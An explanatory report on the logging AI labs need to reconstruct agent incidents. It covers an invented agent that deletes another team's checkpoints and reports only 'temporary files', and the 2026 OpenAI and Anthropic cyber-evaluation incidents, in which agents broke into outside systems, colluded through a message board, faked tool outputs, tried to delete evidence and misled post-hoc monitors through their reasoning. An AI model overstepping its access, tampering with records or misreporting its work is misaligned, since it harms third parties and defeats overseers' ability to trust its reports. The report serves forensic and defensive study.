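# What an AI lab must log to reconstruct incidents

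## What an investigation needs to find out, and what counts as a record

Incident reconstruction means establishing what a system did, and what led to it, after something has gone wrong. Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal reporting systems for this purpose, which collect near-misses as well as accidents (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). AI labs took up the task more recently. A language model that works as an agent can run commands, edit files, send messages and hand work to other agents, often with no person watching. If it deletes the wrong data or accesses a system it had no reason to touch, investigators have to rely on whatever the surrounding software recorded at the time.

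### How an agent works, and where it leaves traces

A language model takes in text and generates more text, which other software turns into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents generally follow the same outline. A program called the harness assembles the model's input: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools, a description of the machine and its permissions, and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that software act for it, such as by running a command or fetching a page. The executor carries out the tool call, and may be part of the harness or a separate program on another machine. The harness adds the result to the input and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message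 with no tool call. A session is one continuous run of a model on a task, from its first input to its end. A transcript is the stored record of a session, with its inputs, reasoning, outputs, tool calls and results.

In an invented case, a researcher at a lab tells an agent that the nightly evaluation failed because the disk is full, and asks it to free some space and run the evaluation again. The lab's servers have already loaded the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Weights and system prompts are both artefacts, stored files that determine behaviour, and reading one into a running system is an artefact load. The harness sends the request to the model with its instructions and tool list, and the model generates a tool call to list directories by size. The executor runs the command and returns a list that includes one very large directory, `runs_old`. The model's next tool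 call deletes it. The lab has set the harness to approve commands on this storage without asking anyone, so the executor passes the deletion to a shared storage server and gets back an empty result, which is what a successful deletion looks like. The evaluation runs and passes, and the agent's last message reports that it cleared some temporary files. The next morning, another team finds that six weeks of checkpoints, the saved states of a half-trained model, are gone.

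Software could have made a record at each of these points:

| Point in the session | What a record made there could hold | What could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | Which weights and settings went into service | Model server |
| Assembling the input | Instructions, tool list and request, as sent | Harness |
| Running the model | The full text the model processed, its reasoning and its output | Model server |
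| Approving the deletion | The person or setting that let it through | Harness, or a separate authorization server |
| Carrying it out | The command, the account, the time and the result | Executor |
| Taking effect | The files that disappeared | Storage server |
| Returning the result | What went back into the model's input | Harness |
| Ending the session | The last message, and the state of the disk | Harness; storage server |

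Some of these rows can differ even though they look like duplicates. In Codex, according to Bolin, the server decides the order of the first items in the prompt and supplies the system message, and the harness receives the model's reasoning as a summary with an encrypted block. A file saved by the harness alone would therefore lack part of the model's input and part of its output.

The model's working input is no substitute for a record either, although it grows with every step and looks like one. When a Codex conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the input with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. If the disk-clearing session had run for a few more hours, the directory listing and the deletion might both have dropped out of the input. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, warns of a related loss, since text that someone planted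 to manipulate an agent may exist only before or during the run.

Even a full transcript records only the session, not the state of the world outside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The "temporary files" in the invented session present the same problem, with worse consequences.

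### The investigator's questions

Investigators of the lost checkpoints have to find out what happened, in what order, which model did it, on whose instruction, with what access, what it affected, and whether anything is missing from the records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list of five questions that also includes whether the action complied with policy.

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the details of each action and the order in which the actions happened. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Similarly, an entry for the deletion that read "shell command, success" would show when the agent acted but not which directory was involved. Order matters because the same action can mean different things depending on what preceded it. In another of their examples, a policy check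 blocks an agent's email, and the agent sends a second version after a person approves it. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell an ordinary run from a retry designed to get around the check.

Putting events in order also means joining entries from several machines whose clocks may be out of sync. Codex gives each tool call an identifier and repeats it on the result, linking the two within one conversation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to a correlation identifier that every system's entries share. Without one, a security team has no reliable way to connect the separate streams of entries when it tries to work out which documents an agent read or under whose authority it sent a message.

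An investigation needs to establish exactly which version of a model was running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) found that after a harm, organisations often cannot establish which version was live or who approved its release. The paper works through the case of a bank whose chatbot steered a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that day, along with the prompt templates, the generation settings and the state of the rollout switches. In many deployments, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. A product name does not supply them, and a name is even less useful inside a lab, where several experimental versions may be running under the same one.

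The source of an instruction can be several steps away from the action. In the invented session, a researcher asked for disk space and the model picked the directory. In other cases, one agent delegates to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, and a log of the final call shows only the last step. Instructions can also arrive through material that an agent reads. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe what the flaw allowed but omit the information needed to show why the model complied. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change history of the defences.

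Investigators need to know which account's access the agent used, as well as what it was told to do. The researcher never told the agent to touch another team's files, but some account had permission to delete them. It could have been the researcher's, the project's or one the agent had obtained for itself. Investigators can usually establish what the action affected only from the affected system, here the storage server.

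The hardest of these questions is whether anything is missing from the records, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof of why. Suppose the only records come from the agent and the team that runs it. If the agent did one forbidden thing and the log left it out, the files would be identical to those from a run in which the agent did exactly what was logged. No method of reading the files can distinguish the two cases, so an investigator who certifies that nothing else happened is guessing. One well-attested deletion is enough to refute a claim that the agent never deleted another team's data, but supporting the claim requires a record from some point that every deletion has to pass through and that the agent's operators do not control.

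Investigators will be unable to answer some questions, and they should report that too. A worked example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching includes an email with no approval on file. The approvals log for the hour it was sent was lost during a storage migration. The correct finding is "undecidable" rather than a violation, because the lost log may have contained an approval.

### Debugging logs and evidence

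*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each log entry concerns one event, and an event is any observable occurrence. The definition is deliberately broad because the same logs are used to tune performance, record what users did and investigate attacks.

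Debugging and incident investigation need different logs. An engineer hunting a bug wants recent, searchable data that is cheap to store. They can keep one session in a hundred, cut long outputs short and overwrite the oldest entries when space runs out, because a bug that matters will happen again. But an incident may happen only once, and if the lab keeps one session in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that it has no record of the session in which the checkpoints disappeared. An agent told to free disk space could also reasonably have deleted the debugging logs.

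ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard on records management, distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence. It defines evidence as proof that is created in the normal course of business and is "inviolate and complete". So a transcript's format does not make it evidence. The lab has to decide beforehand what the software must write, who can alter it, and how long it is kept before deletion (its retention period). *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of an open-source agent, similarly separates ordinary debugging logs from security-relevant evidence, which should let investigators work out what the agent saw, what authority it used and which outside component influenced the result. Ojewale and colleagues note that systems for tracking machine-learning work record data versions and settings in detail but often omit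 who approved a change and why.

### Four properties of a useful record

A set of records is complete if every event within its agreed scope has an entry with the details an investigator needs. It is accurate if the entries matched the events when the software wrote them. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed entries since, and it is available if the people entitled to see it can obtain it in usable form for as long as they need it. ISO's comparable set is authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. Ojewale and colleagues ask for coverage, correct sequence, immutability and accessibility, but do not list accuracy separately.

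In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log kept by aider, a coding agent. A digest, or cryptographic hash, is a short fixed-length value computed from data, which changes if the data change. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the sequence. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected but are not necessarily prevented. Dai and colleagues then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the records were already false when they were written, and a hash chain detects only later changes.

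A record can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with it. The same team ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released. It accepts only one tool call at a time, so when a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Gaps of this sort, or from calls with an argument the harness would not accept, affected 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The faulty records looked as orderly as the rest, and the team found the gaps only because a separate program had kept its own copy of the traffic.

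A careful reader probably could not have caught these alterations reliably. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each record, the AI reader that was best at telling the copies apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, voting by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

A loss of availability is harder to notice. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps. Availability also extends only to people entitled to see the records, because transcripts hold personal data and secrets, and opening them to all staff would risk another incident.

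### Who might damage the records, and who will want them

An intruder has the most obvious motive to erase records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who compromises an agent and then erases the evidence, and reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems. An employee with administrator rights can erase records without breaking in, and may be tempted to if the incident began with their own mistake. They may also delete records while clearing out old files.

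The model itself is a less familiar source of false records. It acts while the harness is still writing the log, so a false entry can be in place before any protection against later changes applies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, over 7% of the transcripts studied contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked, and that all of these fakes were easily noticed tests. Records can also be lost through ordinary faults, such as a full disk, a dropped connection, or a harness that discards what it cannot parse. These faults are probably the most common cause of loss.

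How far a record can be trusted depends largely on which program writes it and who controls it afterwards. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote records. The usual remedy starts with moving records off-host, to a separately administered system other than the one whose activity they describe. A program called a collector sends them from the machine to the log store. The store should be append-only, so that new records can be added but old ones cannot be changed or deleted. The collector should hold a write-only credential, which lets it add records but not read, overwrite or delete them. An intruder who captures the machine can then send false records from that moment on, but cannot change or delete those already sent.

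The lab is normally the first to want the records, so that it can stop the harm and fix the cause. An affected party, such as the team that lost its checkpoints or a company whose server an agent entered, has a narrower interest in what the agent touched, what it took, and whether it is still there. Outside investigators have to ask whether the lab has given them everything. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, noted limits in the completeness of the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and OpenAI then supplied a broader set.

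Regulators can rely on legal duties to keep records, though these duties can be vague about what the records must contain. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 at the earliest, but Zhao and colleagues observe that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A court will also consider who produced the record. Dai and colleagues took their title from the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it. A lab that defends itself with transcripts recorded only by its own harness is in a similar position, even if the transcripts are honest.

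## How two labs reconstructed incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither lab had recognised the break-ins as they happened, so investigators had to reconstruct them from stored transcripts and server data. Each lab's initial selection of transcripts left out relevant sessions, which the lab discovered while preparing or checking material for outside investigators.

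### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment for running code, which OpenAI meant to cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the containers all had access to one internal server that supplied software packages, and agents found that they could leave messages for each other there. By Greenblatt's count, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI dates the main events in its technical report on the incident:

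| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to the package server, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message there, asking for a missing file |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
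| 5 July | The server has failed under the agents' traffic, and a second alert leads responders to signs that someone has gained administrator access. They take the server offline and preserve its storage |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume, with a rebuilt server |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
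| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the Hugging Face incident |

An internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board around 26 May, well before the break-in and a month before the first alert. Yet according to OpenAI, the board's existence was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it now runs on models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the transcripts already contained the warning signs, but OpenAI had no system that read them in time.

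The two companies needed each other's records to make the connection. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Several people can obtain the same leaked credential, so the matching credentials showed only that a connection was possible. The server name and the account were much harder to explain as coincidence.

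By then the agents' first stray file was exactly three months old, which matters for how long a lab should keep its logs.

### What METR and Redwood had to work with

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt, of Redwood, and METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They could ask for data but had no direct access to the systems that held it. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning.

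OpenAI copied the board from the package server on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents had started the names of their messages with the same two letters, so the investigators filtered for these, which left 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. Grouping the fragments left a little over 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

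The transcripts came in two sets. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This kind of search finds agents that took steps investigators already know about. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. Of the 1,196, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

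Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no times, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Because many of the agents ran for days, it was hard to establish which agent did what first. The investigators estimated the missing times by finding steps where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spacing the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at its 100th step and 11:00 at its 200th, they would date the 150th to 10:30, even if one slow command had taken up most of the hour.

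To check this method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring times in about 139,000 cases. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes of the true time. However, the test favoured stretches where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was about nine hours out. OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators thought they already knew the times of ten of these, and they were right to within seconds. They had estimated the other ten, and were right to within a few minutes. The lookup showed that exact times for at least some actions existed somewhere in OpenAI's systems, but not in the transcripts that investigators needed to read.

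Because the times were estimated, the order of some events remained uncertain. The analysis placed one apparent case of tampering before the message board existed. Greenblatt thinks this was a mistake, but could not tell whether the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not tampered with anything.

Even exact times can leave it unclear what an agent was doing. OpenAI's timeline puts the first post on the rebuilt server's message board at 16:01 on 8 July. Greenblatt dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and reports that the agent that wrote it had discovered seven hours earlier that it could write to that part of the server, and had made some test entries. Both accounts probably refer to the same write at about 16:00. The server could record that an agent had created an entry, but only the agent's reasoning showed that the agent was not yet trying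 to contact anyone.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on events before 6 July. OpenAI reports that it preserved the compromised server's storage on 5 July. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI switched to a freshly initialised server on 6 July and attested that this erased all the messages on the old board. Both statements can be true if responders kept a copy of the old storage and the new server started empty. OpenAI's timeline gives this some support because it dates messages from May and June to the minute, but those details could also have come from transcripts or other logs. Neither account specifies whether the preserved storage included the messages. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and for the period from 26 June to 6 July they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps. A short note from the responders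 listing what they had copied and from where would have cleared this up.

### Estimating how much was missing

The investigators had two records of the same events, the board and the transcripts, made by different programs. They used the board to measure the gaps in the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. Complete transcripts would contain that action for every message, so the share of messages they could not trace estimates how much is missing.

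On the second visit, the investigators had only the 285 transcripts to work from. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI looked more thoroughly and traced six. It then ran a larger test, with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators had been drawing conclusions about the attack from less than a third of the activity, which they could hardly have known from the transcripts alone. Greenblatt and the others had flagged the limitation in their draft report, and OpenAI responded by collecting the larger set.

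With the larger set, the investigators drew a new sample and this time found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. For six more, they identified a likely author but not the action. In some of these cases, the agent had posted the message after its transcript broke off. In others, the system had reset the agent's container to an earlier state, which also removed the agent's recent activity from the transcript. The investigators concluded that they had identified the right agents for well over 95% of the board's activity and had a record of the activity itself for a little over 90%. A separate estimate, based on how often containers were reset and for how long, suggested that resets caused a loss of 3% to 4%.

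A sample of 100 messages is small. By the usual formula for a proportion, 93 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. The same success rate in 1,000 messages would have narrowed the range to between 91% and 94%. An AI agent did the tracing, so a larger sample would mainly have required more computing time.

An agent that never used the board could not have appeared in any sample of its messages. OpenAI had also selected the larger set of transcripts because they mentioned the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have been missing from both records. Agents also left messages in other parts of the package server and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the server. That figure fits what Greenblatt saw, but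 the investigators did not check it carefully. They also could not rule out that other models had played a small part. OpenAI's own list of models was incomplete, and it found one more low-traffic checkpoint of the research model's family six days after reporting that the family had been shut down.

### Whether the agents had altered the evidence

The agents had a motive for tampering because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had cheated, although OpenAI had not set one up. They also gained the ability to tamper. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents could create their own administrator credentials for the package server from 13 July, and by 19 July they had taken control of machines it ran on. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July.

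For up to a week, an agent might have been able to edit or delete messages on the board. Greenblatt found agents that had tried to delete messages, but none that had succeeded. Greenblatt thinks tampering is unlikely to have made a material difference, partly because the agents had little to gain from it. But agents had altered other things on the same server, where they replaced a trusted container image with their own. The investigators also had no transcripts from 14 to 19 July, when tampering would have been easiest. If OpenAI had copied the board before 13 July, the investigators could have compared that copy with the later version.

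Greenblatt reports falsified tool calls in over 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave investigators, nearly all of which came from one week of one evaluation. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both could be correct if the automated graders and monitors read logs from another source, but OpenAI does not explain in its report whether they do. Its statement also covers only the attempts it noticed. For ExploitGym, the part about graders matters little, since no grader there read the transcripts for signs of cheating.

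The statements would also agree if OpenAI meant only that no agent had changed an entry after it was logged. Greenblatt found no successful case of that either. The falsified results were already false when they entered the transcript, a weakness Dai and colleagues demonstrated with aider's log.

More transcripts were probably affected than the 96 the investigators counted, because their search missed at least one case they knew about. Skilful tampering might also leave no trace in a transcript. Greenblatt argues that the agents would have had to progress from crude tests to perfect concealment, so some middling attempts should have turned up. This is reasonable, but it depends on the search being good enough to catch those attempts. OpenAI could test the argument more directly by comparing the transcripts with a record produced independently of the agents' containers.

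### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had no alerts, failed server or public announcement by a victim to work from. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it started looking for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents by 24 July. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run with an outside company, Irregular, had left the connection open, and Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

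In a second report, on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search for the review because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent explores the data instead of applying one fixed test to every transcript. The search missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January.

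Anthropic does not explain why the search missed the batch of January transcripts, but the error seems to have happened before transcripts were checked for signs of a break-in. The figure of 141,006 looked like a count of all the runs at risk, but it covered only the runs that Anthropic believed to be at risk. Reading the collected transcripts more carefully would not have helped, because the January ones were not among them. To guard against this, a lab can have the system that launches runs keep a list of every run, so that staff can check that they have a transcript for each one.

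Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Having a capable model read them all closely would be very expensive, so Anthropic searched in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. In the second, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

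If the first stage of a two-stage search catches 95% of incidents and the second catches 90% of those, the whole search catches about 86%. The second stage can't recover a transcript that the first missed, so it makes sense for the first to flag transcripts broadly and accept many false alarms. A scan for addresses could still miss a session if the harness had truncated long outputs or the transcript ended too early.

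The second stage has the opposite difficulty of avoiding false alarms. The four incidents involved seven runs among 9.2 million transcripts. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, staff would have had about 9,200 false alarms to review. This creates pressure to make the second stage stricter about what it flags, which risks dismissing a real incident.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but does not prove much. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones.

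Random sampling would have been of little use to Anthropic, which needed to rule out something very rare. It worked well for METR and Redwood because they wanted to know whether their transcripts covered most of the activity or only a fraction of it, and 100 messages were enough to tell. If Anthropic's staff had checked 100,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag and found no incidents, the rest could still contain up to about 14,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. A second record would have been more useful, such as network logs showing which test machines had contacted outside addresses. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly.

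The result also depends on what Anthropic counted as severe. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which Anthropic rated significantly less serious. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to get data behind a token or a fee. Tests run by others may reveal other incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

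### Working out why a model acted

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the transcripts and decided that Claude's own statements were too weak a basis for firm conclusions about its beliefs.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. To find out whether the model could have known that these systems were real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the session, without any context, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the session, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of the results of its actions as signs of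 the real internet.

Anthropic also went back to points in the session, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. When the edited text stated outright that a host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on with the task. This is an inference about the model's reasons, because the edits and simulated tool results could not reproduce the original environment exactly, but it is better supported than the July account.

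These experiments were possible because Anthropic had kept the full text of the tool results shown to the separate instances and could still run the model. METR and Redwood could not run similar experiments on OpenAI's research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

### AI models as analysts

Neither investigation could have covered so much material without AI models doing most of the reading. At about three-quarters of a word per token, a person would need some 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and many of the transcripts from OpenAI were several times that long. The METR and Redwood investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people then had to read. The investigators never read much of the output from several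 of the twelve sweeps they ran over the full set.

One of Greenblatt's three reservations about this arrangement is that the analysts made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analyst to review the episode. It suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had obtained approval from the message board, but that approval had come from other agents taking part in the attack.

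The last reservation is that the analysts might have been dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident, and it had worked with other agents on things it knew were out of bounds. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but it would have meant giving OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to a competitor's model.

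Numbers from such an analysis depend heavily on how investigators word the question. In one sweep, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser versions put the figure at around 50%. A sweep for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were genuine. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the investigators counted them only after writing a sweep specifically for them. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own AI graders, whose outputs it could not fully check. It trusts comparisons, in which the same grader assesses two versions of a transcript, more than any single rate.

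A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor that reviews sessions after they end would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also cause a monitor to miss harm. In the incident with Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and the tool calls and results alone did not trigger it. An investigator would therefore do better to run the analysis both with and without the reasoning, and have a person read the sessions where the results differ.

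## Recording model sessions: prompts, context, reasoning and settings

The transcripts that METR and Redwood worked from lacked exact times and some of the agents' activity, and details like these are difficult or impossible to recover later. A lab therefore has to decide beforehand which model sessions its software will record and what it will record from them.

### The fields of a session record

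Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three categories and identify the records that would help test them. System factors, such as training data, the system prompt or a fault in the harness, belong to the agent whatever its task. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the task, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, making a bad choice or carrying out a sensible plan incorrectly. The term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. Causes from different categories often combine, as when a vague system prompt leads an agent to misread a request.

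Applied to a session record, their analysis gives the following:

| Field | What to store | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text and its digest | System |
| User input | The request as the user sent it, with attachments | Contextual |
| Retrieved text | Each document, page, email or tool result, and its source | Contextual |
| Harness steps, including classifier verdicts | What each filter or parser received and returned | System |
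| Reasoning | The full text the model generated | All three |
| Output | Replies and tool calls | All three |
| Identifiers and times | User, session, parent agent, model version, time of each step | All three |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed, length limit and similar | All three, mainly through replay |

We add the parent agent (the agent that started the session) to their list. If the agent in the disk-clearing session had handed the cleaning to a subagent, the parent's transcript might contain only the subagent's report that it had freed some space. To trace that report to the deletion, an investigator needs the subagent's record to include the parent's session identifier and the tool call that launched the subagent.

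The log needs to identify the exact version of the system prompt, because a small edit can change the model's behaviour in every session that uses it. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages would not have explained this. A version name is not exact enough. *Agent Incident Forensics*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes a colleague who fixes a typo in "prompt-v3.1" and republishes it under the same name. A digest of the prompt would change even though the name did not. The post recommends treating the sampling settings the same way, because teams that version their prompts carefully often forget them.

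Labs should log every verdict from classifiers, the models that screen conversations for danger. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a compact verdict: whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This is a good template for a log entry, though investigators would also want the classifier's version and what the software did as a result of the verdict. They also need an explicit entry when a classifier does not run, because a blank field could otherwise mean either that it found nothing or that it did not run.

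A lab should keep transcripts, not just verdicts on whether they are harmful. On Claude Fable 5, one method for flagging harmful conversations caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A lab that kept only the flagged conversations would lose the other 22% of potentially harmful ones and still store about 10,000 harmless ones for every million it processed.

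### Working through EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues used public information about EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, to suggest a possible cause in each category, but they could not confirm how the failure happened.

Copilot's harness didn't catch the malicious email or stop the data from leaving, which points to a system factor. Logs from the filters would show whether they had examined the email and passed it, or had never received it. Microsoft would need better filters in the first case and would need to connect the existing ones in the second.

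The email is the contextual factor. Investigators need its exact text to find out which wording triggered the failure. That includes any text invisible to a human reader, which a screenshot of the inbox would miss.

The model's cognitive error may have been to mistake the hidden commands for the user's own request, or to recognise that they came from someone else and comply anyway. Its reasoning might help show which it was, but investigators should look at the assembled input first. If the harness pasted in the email without marking where it began and ended, the model had little evidence of who wrote the commands, and the harness is more to blame than the model.

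After a repair, investigators can run the saved input through the patched system, then reword the hidden instructions and run it again. This shows whether the patch fixed the flaw or only blocked one version of the attack. They can use the change history to see which defences were in place each time.

### Why the exact input matters

The conversation a user sees often differs from what the model processed. Harnesses compact long histories and trim bulky tool results. According to tianpan.co, they may also insert retrieved documents, add a hidden suffix or pass on a request that a safety filter has rewritten.

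Suppose the researcher in the disk-clearing session had begun by telling the agent to leave other teams' directories alone. Hours later, the harness replaced the early turns with a summary that left this out, and the agent then deleted `runs_old`. An investigator who had only the full conversation would probably conclude that the model had ignored a direct instruction. The exact input would show that the instruction was no longer there, so the fault lay in the summary. Without a record of that input, the lab could easily retrain the model when it needed to repair the harness.

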